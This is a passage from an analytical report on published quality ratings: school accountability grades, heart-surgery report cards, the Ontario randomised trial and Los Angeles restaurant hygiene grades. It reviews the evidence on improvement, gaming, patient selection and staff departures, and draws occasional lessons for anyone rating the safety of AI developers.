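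*How accountability pressure on failing schools affects student achievement* (Chiang, 2009) used a similar design to separate real reform from gaming. According to *Short Run Impacts of Accountability on School Quality* (Rockoff and Turner, 2010), the two Florida studies show that failing schools substantially changed their timetables and teacher training, and spent more on technology and curriculum development.

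### New York City's first grades

Schools in New York City had only a few months to respond to their first letter grades. The city gave the grades to principals on 24 September 2007 and published them on 5 November. Pupils took English tests in January and maths tests in March, which probably left schools too little time to replace staff or redesign their timetables. Unlike Florida, the city gave low-graded schools no extra money, and its penalties were more severe. Schools with a D or an F had to set formal improvement targets and risked closure or the removal of their principal. In December the city announced that it would close or phase out nine of them.

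Rockoff and Turner studied 985 schools, of which 4% got an F and 9% got a D. By the following spring, the gap in average maths scores between A schools and F schools had shrunk from 23.8 points to 19.1. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, especially since more than half of a school's overall score depended on its pupils' progress over a year, which is a noisy measure. So the researchers compared schools just above and just below the cutoffs between grades. They found that getting an F instead of a D raised scores by 2.1 points in maths and 1.8 in English, and that getting a D instead of a C raised maths scores by 2.1 points. An F raised maths scores by about 0.1 standard deviations of pupils' scores relative to a C, and English scores by about 0.05 relative to a D. The same comparison showed no significant differences in pupils' test scores from the year before.

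Schools with an A may have done slightly worse than those with a B. The evidence is weak, but it fits the decline in maths among pupils of top-rated teachers in Los Angeles.

Parents' opinions of schools with a D or an F also improved. But parents' answers to the city's survey counted towards the school's next grade, so some parents may have answered generously to help their school. Pupils at low-graded schools reported less group work and fewer hands-on activities, which suggests that teachers concentrated more on the tests.

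### Wales abolishes its league tables

From 1992 to 2001, the government published tables of secondary schools' exam results in England and Wales, and newspapers turned them into rankings. In July 2001 the new Welsh government abolished the tables in Wales, while England continued to publish them. Pupils in Wales still took the same exams, inspectors still visited, and local authorities still discussed results with schools.

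Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, used difference-in-differences to compare Welsh schools with similar English ones, adjusting for how well pupils had done at 14. They estimate that abolishing league tables lowered Welsh pupils' results at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, by a total of 1.92 grades per pupil (0.086 standard deviations), or about one grade in each of two subjects. The share of pupils with at least five good passes fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to England.

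The losses were largest at schools with the poorest and weakest pupils. In the worst-performing quarter of schools, pupils fell three GCSE grades behind their English peers, according to Tes' *Abolishing league tables impacts results*. Schools in the top quarter of the league tables had no detectable losses. This makes sense if the tables worked by embarrassing schools, because those near the top had little reason to be embarrassed.

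The most worrying alternative explanation is that new vocational qualifications counted towards GCSE totals. England introduced them in 2005 and Wales in 2007, and schools used them mostly for weaker pupils. The estimated loss was largest in 2006, at 3.88 grades, but it was still 2.03 grades in 2008, when both countries had the qualifications. Even among the weakest tenth of English pupils, they made up only 9.5% of total points. A general decline in Welsh schooling also seems unlikely. Welsh primary schools, which had never had league tables, improved relative to English ones over the same period, though the two countries' primary results may not be fully comparable.

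The study therefore provides fairly strong evidence that publication had been helping. Bergman and Hill found that publication led to sorting of pupils in Los Angeles, but abolition in Wales had no systematic effect on how pupils of different abilities or backgrounds were spread among schools over the following years. Wales reversed the abolition in 2011, partly because of publicity about these findings, according to the University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice*.

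### Publicity and penalties

The table compares what schools faced in each place. Effects are in SDs of pupils' results.

| | What schools faced | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, F grade in 2002 | Publicity, state oversight and help, threat of vouchers | +0.06 to +0.14 in maths, +0.06 to +0.10 in reading |
| New York City, F grade in 2007 | Publicity, improvement targets, threat of closure or a new principal | +0.10 in maths (against a C), +0.05 in English (against a D) |
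| Wales, end of league tables | Loss of publicity, no change in formal penalties | −0.09 in exam points |

The American estimates measure the effect of a worse grade when every school's grade is public. They therefore miss any improvement that all the schools shared, as Bergman and Hill's comparison does. The Welsh estimate measures the effect of publishing at all, which is closer to what a new rater of AI developers would want to know.

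In Florida, schools with a D also received state help and inspections, so these can't explain much of the difference between an F and a D. The remaining explanations are mainly the stigma of an F and the threat of vouchers. The threat was quite mild in practice. Only 5–10% of newly eligible pupils used a voucher, and Rouse and colleagues report that Chiang found no evidence that an F made principals more likely to lose their jobs. Principals and teachers told interviewers that they saw an F as a social stigma. But people can respond to a threat that is rarely carried out, so it isn't possible to say how much of the effect came from stigma alone.

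It is even harder to separate the effects of penalties and publicity in the New York study, because the two arrived within weeks of each other. When Rockoff and Turner left out the nine schools that were due to close, the estimated effects generally rose slightly. This would be expected if schools with nothing left to lose responded less, but staff at a closing school also have other concerns.

The abolition of league tables in Wales comes closest to a test of publicity alone, although English and Welsh schools also had a financial reason to care about the tables, since funding follows pupils and parents could use the rankings to choose a school. If fear of losing pupils had driven the improvement, abolishing the tables should have done more harm where schools had many competitors nearby. Burgess and colleagues found no such systematic difference. As with the Wisconsin hospitals, concern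 for reputation seems a better explanation than fear of losing customers.

Other evidence suggests that publicity alone isn't enough. Burgess and colleagues cite a comparison of American states by Eric Hanushek and Margaret Raymond, who found that school accountability significantly raised test scores only where poor results had direct consequences, such as vouchers or lost bonuses for teachers. The British tables may have worked without formal penalties because they were unusually prominent. National and local newspapers printed them every year, and people knew where their local schools stood. Few AI safety ratings get that much attention.

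### Whether good teachers leave

A low grade could make a school worse by driving away the strong teachers it needs in order to improve. They can usually find another job more easily than weak teachers, and may not want a failing school on their record. If they leave, results fall, the next grade may be lower, and more strong teachers leave. THE Journal's *Do Low School Accountability Grades Drive Teachers Away?* (2018) describes this fear as a "negative quality spiral", in which the best pupils follow the best teachers out. An AI developer with a poor safety grade could lose its safety researchers in the same way.

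The damage could build up slowly. Suppose a school has ten strong teachers and ten weak ones, and 10% of each group leave every year. An F doubles the rate for strong teachers to 20%, and half of the replacements are strong. After one year the school has 9.5 strong teachers, a change parents would hardly notice. But if the higher rate continues, the number eventually settles between six and seven. It would fall further if the F also put off strong applicants.

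Feng, Figlio and Sass (2018), in *School accountability and teacher mobility*, used Florida's 2002 change of grading formula to test whether school grades affect which teachers leave. The change surprised both teachers and principals. It raised the grades of 42% of schools and lowered those of 9%, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the paper. Teachers became more likely to leave schools that received an F, and the increase was larger for the best teachers, judged by their pupils' test scores. Other grade changes mostly had no effect on who left. In the paper's 2010 version, the average differences in quality between teachers who stayed and those who left were "not large".

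Test scores in Florida's F schools rose despite the loss of good teachers, at least in the first year. In New York City, by contrast, a study by the economist Rebecca Dizon-Ross found that pressure from the grades improved both the retention and the recruitment of teachers at the lowest-graded schools, THE Journal reports. She concluded from teachers' survey answers that this happened because low grades led principals to work harder and teachers appreciated the change, according to the Fordham Institute's *Can school accountability policies improve working conditions?*.

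It isn't clear why the two places differed. Timing may have mattered, because Florida announced its grades in June, when teachers can easily change schools, while New York announced its first grades after the school year had begun. The New York result suggests that staff don't always leave a low-rated organisation, and that they may stay if its managers respond well.

Penalties might also drive away people who would have put up with embarrassment. *Under Pressure*, a nationwide study of the No Child Left Behind Act by Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, found that the threat of penalties made teachers feel less secure in their jobs but had positive or neutral effects on pupils' achievement.

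### How much of the gain was gaming

Teaching to the test is one of the best-documented forms of gaming by schools. Pupils can learn the format of a test's questions without learning the subject. Kane and Staiger give an example from New Jersey, where 86% of pupils passed when asked to add decimals written one above the other, but only 46% passed when the decimals were side by side.

Between 1992 and 1996, Kentucky's fourth-grade maths scores rose four times as much on the test the state used to judge schools as on a national test. The gap probably exaggerates how much schools gamed the state's test, because that test put more emphasis on general problem-solving. But when researchers asked Kentucky's teachers to explain the higher scores, more than half said familiarity with the test had been important, and only 16% credited broad improvements in knowledge and skills.

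Schools can also raise their average by keeping weak pupils out of it. Rouse and colleagues cite evidence that schools under pressure classified more low achievers as learning disabled, so that their scores would not count, and timed suspensions to change who took the test. By 2000, North Carolina excluded 13% of its pupils from the national test. Kane and Staiger calculated that if all of them would have scored at the very bottom, excluding them raised the state's average by 0.25 standard deviations (SD). The state's eighth-grade maths scores rose 0.42 SD more than the rest of the country's between 1992 and 2000, so exclusions could explain at most about 60% of the extra gain. The true share must be lower, because some excluded pupils would have scored above the very bottom and the state already excluded some pupils in 1992.

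Excluding pupils from tests doesn't explain the gains in New York City, where a school's low grade had no effect on its pupils' chance of being tested. Teaching to the test is harder to rule out. Rockoff and Turner point to a randomised experiment in which a short preparation course raised verbal scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, by about 0.08 SD, which is in the same range as the effect of a school receiving an F.

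Burgess and colleagues found that after Wales abolished school league tables, the share of pupils with five good passes, which newspapers had used to rank schools, fell by about the same number of standard deviations as average exam points, which newspapers hadn't used. If the tables had mainly encouraged schools to push pupils over the five-pass line, the first measure should have fallen much more. This is good evidence against gaming of the headline figure, but both measures come from the same exams, so the comparison can't distinguish better teaching from better exam technique.

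## Report cards for heart surgery

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary artery bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. Both states rated individual surgeons as well as hospitals. This gave surgeons a reason to refuse to operate on the sickest patients, since doing so could lower their published death rates. Researchers still disagree about whether these report cards saved lives.

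### How the two states rated surgeons

New York's health commissioner had noticed wide differences between hospitals in deaths and complications, according to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac Surgery Reporting in NY State*. In 1990 the state gave the *New York Times* death rates for hospitals identified only by number, and the names came out the next day. The newspaper *Newsday* had to sue the state to get figures for individual surgeons, according to *Impact of Provider-specific Report Cards on Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Volume*.

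A Pennsylvania state agency began publishing figures for hospitals and surgeons in November 1992, according to *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003). But *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) reports that the early editions probably did not circulate widely, and treats one from May 1998 as the first that mattered. The disagreement affects both studies because each depends on knowing when surgeons first saw their ratings.

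A surgeon's raw death rate depends heavily on how ill the patients are, so both states adjusted for it. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, describe New York's method. Hospitals record whether each bypass patient has any of roughly 40 conditions, such as diabetes or kidney failure. A statistical model uses these records to estimate each patient's chance of dying in hospital, and adding up the chances gives the number of deaths to expect. Then

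risk-adjusted death rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × state average

Suppose 6 of a surgeon's 150 patients die, a raw rate of 4%. If the model predicted 4.5 deaths and the state average is 2%, the risk-adjusted rate is (6 / 4.5) × 2%, or about 2.7%. This is still worse than average, but much closer to it than the raw rate.

New York published these rates every 12 to 18 months and flagged the hospitals that were significantly better or worse than average. The figures were old when they were published. For example, the state released those for 1999 in September 2002.

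### How much of a surgeon's figure is luck

Even perfect risk adjustment can't remove luck. If a surgeon performs 150 operations in a year and each patient has a 2% chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 3, with a standard deviation of √(150 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 1.7. The table compares this surgeon with one who is twice as dangerous.

| Deaths in 150 operations | Death rate that year | Chance if the true rate is 2% | Chance if the true rate is 4% |
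|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Under 1% | 20% | 2% |
| 2 or 3 | 1.3% or 2% | 45% | 13% |
| 4 or 5 | 2.7% or 3.3% | 27% | 30% |
| 6 or more | 4% or higher | 8% | 56% |

Out of 100 surgeons with a true death rate of 2%, about eight will have a recorded rate of 4% or more in a given year. A surgeon with a true rate of 4% has about a 15% chance of appearing average or better that year.

If surgeons' true rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, a single year's figure has a reliability of only about 0.43. Three years of data raise it to about 0.70. According to MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share*, New York publishes surgeons' figures only over three-year periods. This makes the figures steadier but slower to reflect change.

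Surgeons' ratings changed a lot over time. Kolstad found that of the surgeons in Pennsylvania's worst fifth in 1995, only 8% were in the worst fifth in 2000, and 13% were in the best. Many of the others had stopped operating in the state. He took these changes as a sign that surgeons can improve from any starting point, but a very noisy rating would produce the same pattern.

Even so, the ratings contained useful information. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* (Jha and Epstein, 2006) found that patients who picked a top-performing surgeon or hospital from the latest report would have been about half as likely to die as those who picked from the bottom quarter. A rating can therefore be good enough for choosing a surgeon but not for dismissing one, because the patient needs only better odds, whereas dismissing a surgeon who was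 merely unlucky is a serious mistake.

### Hospitals that New York flagged as poor

Cutler and colleagues used data from 1991 to 1999 to compare New York hospitals before and after the state first flagged them for high or low mortality, adjusting for statewide changes. In the year after a high-mortality flag, a hospital lost about 4.9 bypass patients a month, or 10% of the average hospital's volume, though given the margin of error the true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 10 patients a month. In later years the loss was no longer statistically significant, and hospitals flagged for low mortality gained no clear advantage.

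Healthier patients accounted for the whole decline. This makes sense if patients or their cardiologists were choosing the hospital, because patients who need surgery urgently have less time to compare hospitals. But surveys suggested that cardiologists made little use of the reports, and surgeons at flagged hospitals may have chosen to operate less.

Jha and Epstein found no relationship between hospitals' performance and later changes in their market share. This may be compatible with the result from Cutler and colleagues, who studied the few hospitals with an official flag, whereas Jha and Epstein sorted all hospitals by rank. An official warning is much easier to notice than a fall from 12th place to 20th. Even among the flagged hospitals, the clearest loss lasted only a year.

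Quality also seemed to improve at the flagged hospitals. Their risk-adjusted death rate had averaged 3.82% before the flag, against 2.55% for all hospitals. It fell by 1.2 percentage points in the following year, almost to the average. The fall persisted for three years, although the estimates for the second year are less certain.

This looks a lot like regression to the mean, which Cutler and colleagues do not discuss. Luck may well explain some of the 1.2-point fall, but probably not all of it. The state based each flag on results from two or three years earlier, so a hospital usually had some later results by the time it was flagged. Suppose its record before the flag covers three years, of which only the first was unlucky. To raise the three-year average by 1.27 points, that year's death rate would have to be about 3.8 points too high. A typical hospital performed about 600 operations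 a year, so luck alone gives its yearly death rate an SD of about 0.64 points, and an excess of 3.8 points would be about six SDs.

It is less clear that the report cards lowered deaths across the state. New York's death rate fell sharply in the early 1990s, and some studies credited the cards. But Cutler and colleagues cite a comparison by William Ghali and others, who found that between 1990 and 1992 the rate fell about as much in Massachusetts, which had no report card.

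### Refusing the sickest patients

Risk adjustment is supposed to remove the incentive to avoid sick patients. Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why it may not. First, doctors know things about their patients that the state's database doesn't record, so they can turn away those who are sicker than the data suggest. Second, weaker surgeons may do nearly as well as good ones on healthy patients, so they can hide their weakness by avoiding difficult cases. Third, sick patients' results are less predictable. A few unlucky deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of the list, and surgeons may care much more about avoiding a ruinous rating than about getting an excellent one. Small samples make all three problems worse.

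Suppose 1,000 patients need surgery, and 100 of them are very ill in a way the database misses. With surgery, 1% of the healthier patients and 10% of the very ill die. Without it, 20% of the very ill die. If surgeons operate on everybody, 19 patients die and the published death rate is 1.9%. If surgeons refuse the very ill, the published rate falls to 1%, but 29 patients die, including 20 who were refused surgery.

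In a study of only the patients who had the operation, this would look like an improvement. To avoid that mistake, Dranove and colleagues followed about 1.8 million elderly heart attack patients between 1987 and 1994. People go to hospital with heart attacks whether or not their state publishes report cards, and surgeons can't influence which people do. They used difference-in-differences to compare New York and Pennsylvania with the rest of the country.

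They measured how ill patients were by their hospital bills in the year before treatment. Between 1990 and 1994, these bills fell by 7% for bypass patients in the two states and hardly changed for those elsewhere. For heart attack patients, they rose by similar amounts in the two states and elsewhere, so surgeons were operating on healthier people even though the population as a whole hadn't become healthier.

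Heart attack patients in the report-card states became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have bypass surgery within a year, from a base of about 13%, and healthier patients accounted for the whole increase. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens the artery with a small balloon. Treatment also came later. Among the sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks became more common. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, but did not rise significantly under the other. Healthier patients benefited slightly. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

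When Dranove and colleagues repeated the analysis on bypass patients alone, deaths within a year seemed to fall by about one percentage point. They argue that the similar fall found in earlier, favourable studies of New York reflected healthier patients rather than better surgery.

Because of the report cards, more of the sickest patients were treated at teaching hospitals. This helped some of them if, as Dranove and colleagues assume, these hospitals are better at treating difficult cases.

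The evidence of harm is mixed. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59% of cardiologists said that it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients. But as Kolstad points out, the cards were highly contentious, so doctors who opposed them may have exaggerated. Researchers at Duke University found no evidence that access to bypass surgery declined in New York, according to California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*, though their data stopped in 1992. Cutler and colleagues found no fall in very sick patients at flagged hospitals, but their method would miss a fall that affected every hospital in the state.

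The size of the harm is harder to accept, because the rise in heart failure among sicker patients was larger than the fall in the share who had either procedure. Even if every patient who missed out had returned with heart failure, that would not account for the whole rise. Delays may have contributed, and Dranove and colleagues suggest that doctors changed their practice in ways that the data do not show. But only two states had report cards, so something else that happened there could be partly responsible. The results for sicker patients' readmissions do still hold in a comparison with three neighbouring states and after an adjustment for earlier trends. So surgeons probably avoided some sick patients, but it is uncertain how much harm this caused.

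Dranove and colleagues recommend rating hospitals on all patients who arrive with a particular illness, rather than only those who have a particular operation. A hospital could then decline to operate on a heart attack patient, but that patient would still count in its results. A rater of AI developers could reduce a similar problem by choosing the safety tests itself, because a developer that chooses its own tests can leave out those it expects to fail.

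### Whether surgeons cared about money or pride

Kolstad tried to separate two reasons a surgeon might respond to a report card. One is money, since a better rating may attract patients. The other is what he calls "intrinsic" motivation, meaning any wish to perform well that isn't about profit, including the wish to compare well with other surgeons.

Kolstad's method depends on how much a surgeon could learn from the report card, which he measured as the gap between the surgeon's raw and risk-adjusted death rates. Surgeons already knew how many of their patients had died, but not how many would have died under an average surgeon. If 3% of a surgeon's patients died but the risk-adjusted rate was 4%, the patients were healthier than average and the surgeon was worse than the raw figure suggested. The gap was not visibly related to later changes in the number of patients, so any improvement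 among surgeons with a large gap was unlikely to be a response to lost business.

To measure the financial motive, he built a model of how patients choose a surgeon, based on travel distance, quality and other factors. He used it to predict how many patients each surgeon stood to gain or lose because of the report card. Surgeons who faced a stronger financial incentive improved only slightly more.

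Kolstad's data covered 89,406 operations in Pennsylvania. He estimated that the financial response lowered the risk-adjusted death rate by 0.12 percentage points between 1994–95 and 2000, and that the intrinsic response lowered it by 0.45 points. From an initial rate of 3.42%, these are falls of about 3.5% and 13%. The intrinsic response therefore appeared to be about four times as large as the financial one. This fits the finding from the Wisconsin hospitals that poor performers acted without expecting to lose patients.

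Regression to the mean is a serious problem for this estimate. Surgeons who got the worst news improved by about 2.5 points more than those who got no news, but the gap fell to about 0.6 points when Kolstad controlled for their original death rates.

Kolstad's control may not remove all the effects of luck, so some of the remaining 0.6 points could be luck too. He argues that luck should be small because surgeons averaged 240 operations each in the first period, but with a death rate of 3.42%, luck alone would give such a surgeon's rate an SD of about 1.2 points, which is larger than any of the effects he was trying to measure. Luck also has a larger effect on the scores of surgeons with healthy patients. One extra death raises a surgeon's risk-adjusted rate by a fifth of the state average if five deaths were expected, but by only a tenth if ten were expected. Surgeons with the worst news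 tended to have healthy patients, so their scores should regress to the mean faster than others', whereas Kolstad's control assumes that everyone with the same score regresses at the same rate.

Another problem is that the 1998 report may not have given surgeons new information. If they had already seen their ratings in the early 1990s, as Dranove and colleagues assume, they would have had less to learn from it.

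Patient selection seems a less likely explanation. A surgeon who wanted to game the rating might avoid patients with conditions that the state recorded but didn't use in its risk adjustment, so Kolstad looked at those conditions. The surgeons with the worst news treated 12% to 26% fewer such patients. But the conditions had little effect on the chance of dying, and he calculated that avoiding these patients could explain at most 5% of the improvement. This test can't detect selection on things that nobody recorded, or selection that all surgeons practised equally.

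Kolstad suggests that a detailed private report might work as well as a public one if surgeons respond mainly to learning how they compare. But in the Wisconsin experiment, hospitals made greater efforts when their reports were public. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores*, a 2012 blog post by Healthcare Economist, also concludes from two studies that report cards improve quality, and lead surgeons to select patients, only when the public can see them.

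AI developers have less to learn from a published grade than surgeons do, because a developer usually knows more about its own safety work than an outside rater does. A grade based on documents that the company wrote will seldom surprise it, though the company may still be embarrassed to rank below a competitor.

### Surgeons who stopped operating

Report cards can raise average quality even if no surgeon gets better, as long as the worst ones stop operating. Jha and Epstein studied New York's cards from 1989 to 2002 and found that surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each release. MDedge reports that 20% of surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped performing bypass surgery, compared with 5% of the rest. The departures came within two years, according to California Healthline's *Report Cards Might Improve Health Care Quality*.

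This is the reverse of what happened at Florida's F schools, where the best teachers became more likely to leave. An F makes the whole school a less attractive place to work, including for good teachers who can easily find another job. Surgeons are rated individually, so a good surgeon has no reason to leave because a colleague got a bad rating. A grade for an AI developer is closer to a school's because it applies to the whole organization.

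Surgeons leaving after a report improves average quality only slightly at first. Suppose a quarter of surgeons have a true patient death rate of 3% and the rest 2%, for an average of 2.25%. If 20% of the first group and 5% of the second leave, and the remaining surgeons split the patients equally, the average falls only to about 2.22%. It would fall further if surgeons left at these rates after every report and their replacements were no worse than average.

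Some of New York's benefit was a loss to other states. MDedge reports what happened to 25 of the 31 surgeons who left. Nine were still performing bypass surgery outside New York, nine had retired, and seven had taken jobs that didn't involve treating patients.

The report cards may not have caused these departures. The surgeons who left had a median age of 61, and some would have retired soon anyway. Ten of the 18 who answered a question about the report card said it had not influenced their decision, although people may not like to admit that a bad rating ended their career. Jha and Epstein had no comparison group of surgeons without published ratings, and struggling surgeons probably leave more often even where nobody publishes their results.

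Jha nevertheless gave the cards much of the credit in a later article, *Misunderstanding ProPublica* (The Health Care Blog, 2015). He wrote that many of the worst surgeons had moved, stopped operating or improved because poor performance had become harder to justify, not because patients were using the data.

Because chance affects the ratings, it is more troubling when low-rated surgeons stop operating. Some surgeons in the bottom quarter are there through bad luck, and unlike an unlucky school, a surgeon who retires has no chance to score better next time. Epstein warned that labelling the wrong doctors as poor performers could be "extraordinarily disruptive", according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients May Be Making Fatal Mistake Ignoring Bypass Ratings* (2006).

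### Randomised publication in Ontario

*Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care* (Tu, Donovan, Lee and colleagues, 2009) describes EFFECT, an Ontario trial that tested the effect of publishing hospital report cards. The cards covered care for heart attacks and heart failure. The researchers randomised 86 hospitals to have their results published in either January 2004 or September 2005, according to Health Imaging, and compared the two groups.

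Most of the hospitals started at least one project to improve care in response to the report cards, but this made little difference to the care the researchers measured. MDedge's *Report Cards Don't Improve Cardiac Care* reports that only one of 12 indicators for heart attacks improved, and one of six for heart failure. With 18 indicators and the usual 5% threshold for significance, about one would appear to improve by luck. The combined scores for the two conditions did not improve.

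The results for deaths were more hopeful. *Enhanced Feedback for Effective Cardiac Treatment* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports that the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days was 2.5 percentage points lower in the early group. That would be a large benefit, but the evidence for it is weak. The p-value was 0.045, just under the usual threshold, and deaths were a secondary outcome in the trial. Deaths from heart failure did not differ significantly. It is also strange for deaths to fall so much when measured care hardly changed, unless hospitals improved in ways the indicators missed.

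This result is consistent with the Wisconsin experiment, whose finding was about effort. Ontario's hospitals also made an effort, but it didn't lead to much better care. An organisation can set up a committee or a training course quickly without changing what happens to most patients.

The trials also used different comparison groups. In Wisconsin, some comparison hospitals received only a private report and others received nothing. Ontario's delayed hospitals were due to have their results published 20 months later. News coverage of the early results may have pushed them to improve in the meantime, which would hide part of the effect.

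Repeated publication may also matter. Ontario's researchers published the early group's results only once before making the comparison, and they suggested that regular report cards might have worked better, according to MDedge's *Hospital Report Cards Don't Improve Cardiac Care*. New York's hospitals, by contrast, knew that another report would follow. Hibbard's team also thought that a rating needs later editions to show who has improved.

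Ontario's results are still a reason to be cautious about the more favourable research on health care. Most of the studies that Prang and colleagues reviewed were not experiments, so they could have the same problems as the New York and Pennsylvania studies, in which healthier patients or luck can be mistaken for better surgery.

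## Restaurant hygiene grades

The most famous evidence that published grades improve quality comes from restaurants, but it did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) became the first to check it, in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to show in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the health finding in 61% of the policy debates that the 2019 paper examined.

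### How the grade cards worked

The county had inspected restaurants for years, but customers rarely knew the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards, and inspectors began issuing them on 16 January 1998. A restaurant started with 100 points and lost a fixed number for each violation, such as 5 for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for signs of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Below 70, the card showed the numerical score.

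Each of the county's 88 self-governing cities could decide whether to make restaurants display the card. By the end of 1998, about 80% of restaurants were in places that required it. Restaurants elsewhere still got a card but didn't have to display it.

Clean restaurants could have advertised their inspection results before 1998, and the theory of unraveling predicts that they would have, but apparently they didn't. Jin and Leslie suggest that the restaurants lacked a standard format that customers would recognise. Once the format existed, scores rose almost as much where display was voluntary as where it was compulsory. This isn't strong evidence for unraveling, because restaurants in the voluntary cities may have expected display to become compulsory.

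### Scores, sales and hospital admissions

The average inspection score rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 by the end of 1998, mostly because the county changed how it scored restaurants. Jin and Leslie estimate that scores rose by 8.1 points when the county stopped asking inspectors for their overall impression of a restaurant in July 1997, and by another 2.3 points after a second scoring change in March 1998. They attribute 4.4 points, or 0.4 standard deviations of restaurants' scores, to compulsory grade cards and 3.3 points to voluntary ones.

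These estimates depend mainly on comparing scores before and after January 1998, because from then on every inspected restaurant got a card. Inspectors seem to have marked more harshly in the weeks after the television report, which would have lowered some of the "before" scores and probably exaggerates the gain a little.

The evidence on customers is better. Inspections happened at random times, so for much of 1998 some restaurants had cards and others were still waiting for them. Jin and Leslie used sales tax records to compare the two groups' revenue. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did. Compulsory cards raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and lowered it by 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so getting an A instead of a B was worth about $13,000 a year.

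A later project in San Francisco supports the same conclusion. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on the review website Yelp reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones, and that a prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%.

Diners seem to respond more readily than heart patients or house buyers. They see the grade at the door, there is usually another restaurant nearby, and they are the ones who would get ill. Few of these conditions apply to an AI developer's customers. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie doubted that a report card for health insurers would work as well, because customers want different things from an insurer and insurers might focus on the grade itself.

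Jin and Leslie measured the effect on health by comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-related illnesses with other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which dirty kitchens should not affect. In 1998, hospital admissions for food-related illnesses fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles but rose by 3.2% in the rest of the state, while admissions for other digestive disorders in Los Angeles rose by 2.9%. The 20% figure comes from their full statistical model.

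### The end of a salmonella outbreak

Ho and colleagues originally meant to build on this result. They were designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and King County, with hospital admissions as a main outcome, but calculated that admissions varied too much by chance for the trial to reliably detect even a 20% fall. This made them wonder why the effect had been so easy to find in Los Angeles.

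They extended the five years of hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. They also collected the reports of food-borne illness that doctors and laboratories must send to the authorities, going back to 1990 for the main diseases and to 1964 for salmonella. These reports capture many more cases than the hospital data. Between 1995 and 1999, Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella but 1,701 laboratory-confirmed illnesses.

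One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state in the mid-1990s. It appears to have been caused mainly by contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Egg producers introduced testing, vaccination and other safety measures, and cases fell across Southern California for the rest of the decade. Northern California had no such outbreak, so it had no similar decline. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the whole state, and so attributed the end of the outbreak to the grade cards.

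Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, makes this easy to see. The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

| | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998, the first year of the cards, the rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in Orange County.

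Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying Jin and Leslie's model to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. None of them had changed its grading policy, but the model still showed admissions falling by about a quarter, about the same as in their replication for Los Angeles. When they instead used the rest of Southern California as the comparison group for Los Angeles, the effect of the cards disappeared.

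### An error in the model

The model also had a flaw that would have mattered even without an outbreak. It allowed food-related and other digestive admissions to follow different trends in Los Angeles but assumed they followed the same trend everywhere else.

After 1998, food-related hospital admissions fell by about 0.19 in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, while other digestive admissions rose by about 0.09 in both places. These figures are on the study's logarithmic scale, where a change of 0.10 is roughly 10%. The true difference between the two places is therefore close to zero. But the model allows only one trend outside Los Angeles, so it uses the average of the food-related and other digestive changes, a fall of 0.05. Compared with that average, food-related admissions in Los Angeles seem to have fallen by an extra 0.14, and other digestive admissions seem to have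 risen by an extra 0.14. The model's estimate is the gap between these two figures, so it shows a spurious reduction of 0.28.

In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the flawed model falsely showed a significant effect 22% to 51% of the time, depending on the years covered. A sound test would do so 5% of the time.

The health effect persists when only the flaw is corrected. With the rest of California as the comparison group and the original years of data, the estimated reduction shrinks from 0.31 to 0.20 but remains statistically significant. It becomes insignificant when the analysis also includes campylobacter, another leading cause of food poisoning, which makes the results depend less on salmonella.

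### Jin and Leslie's reply

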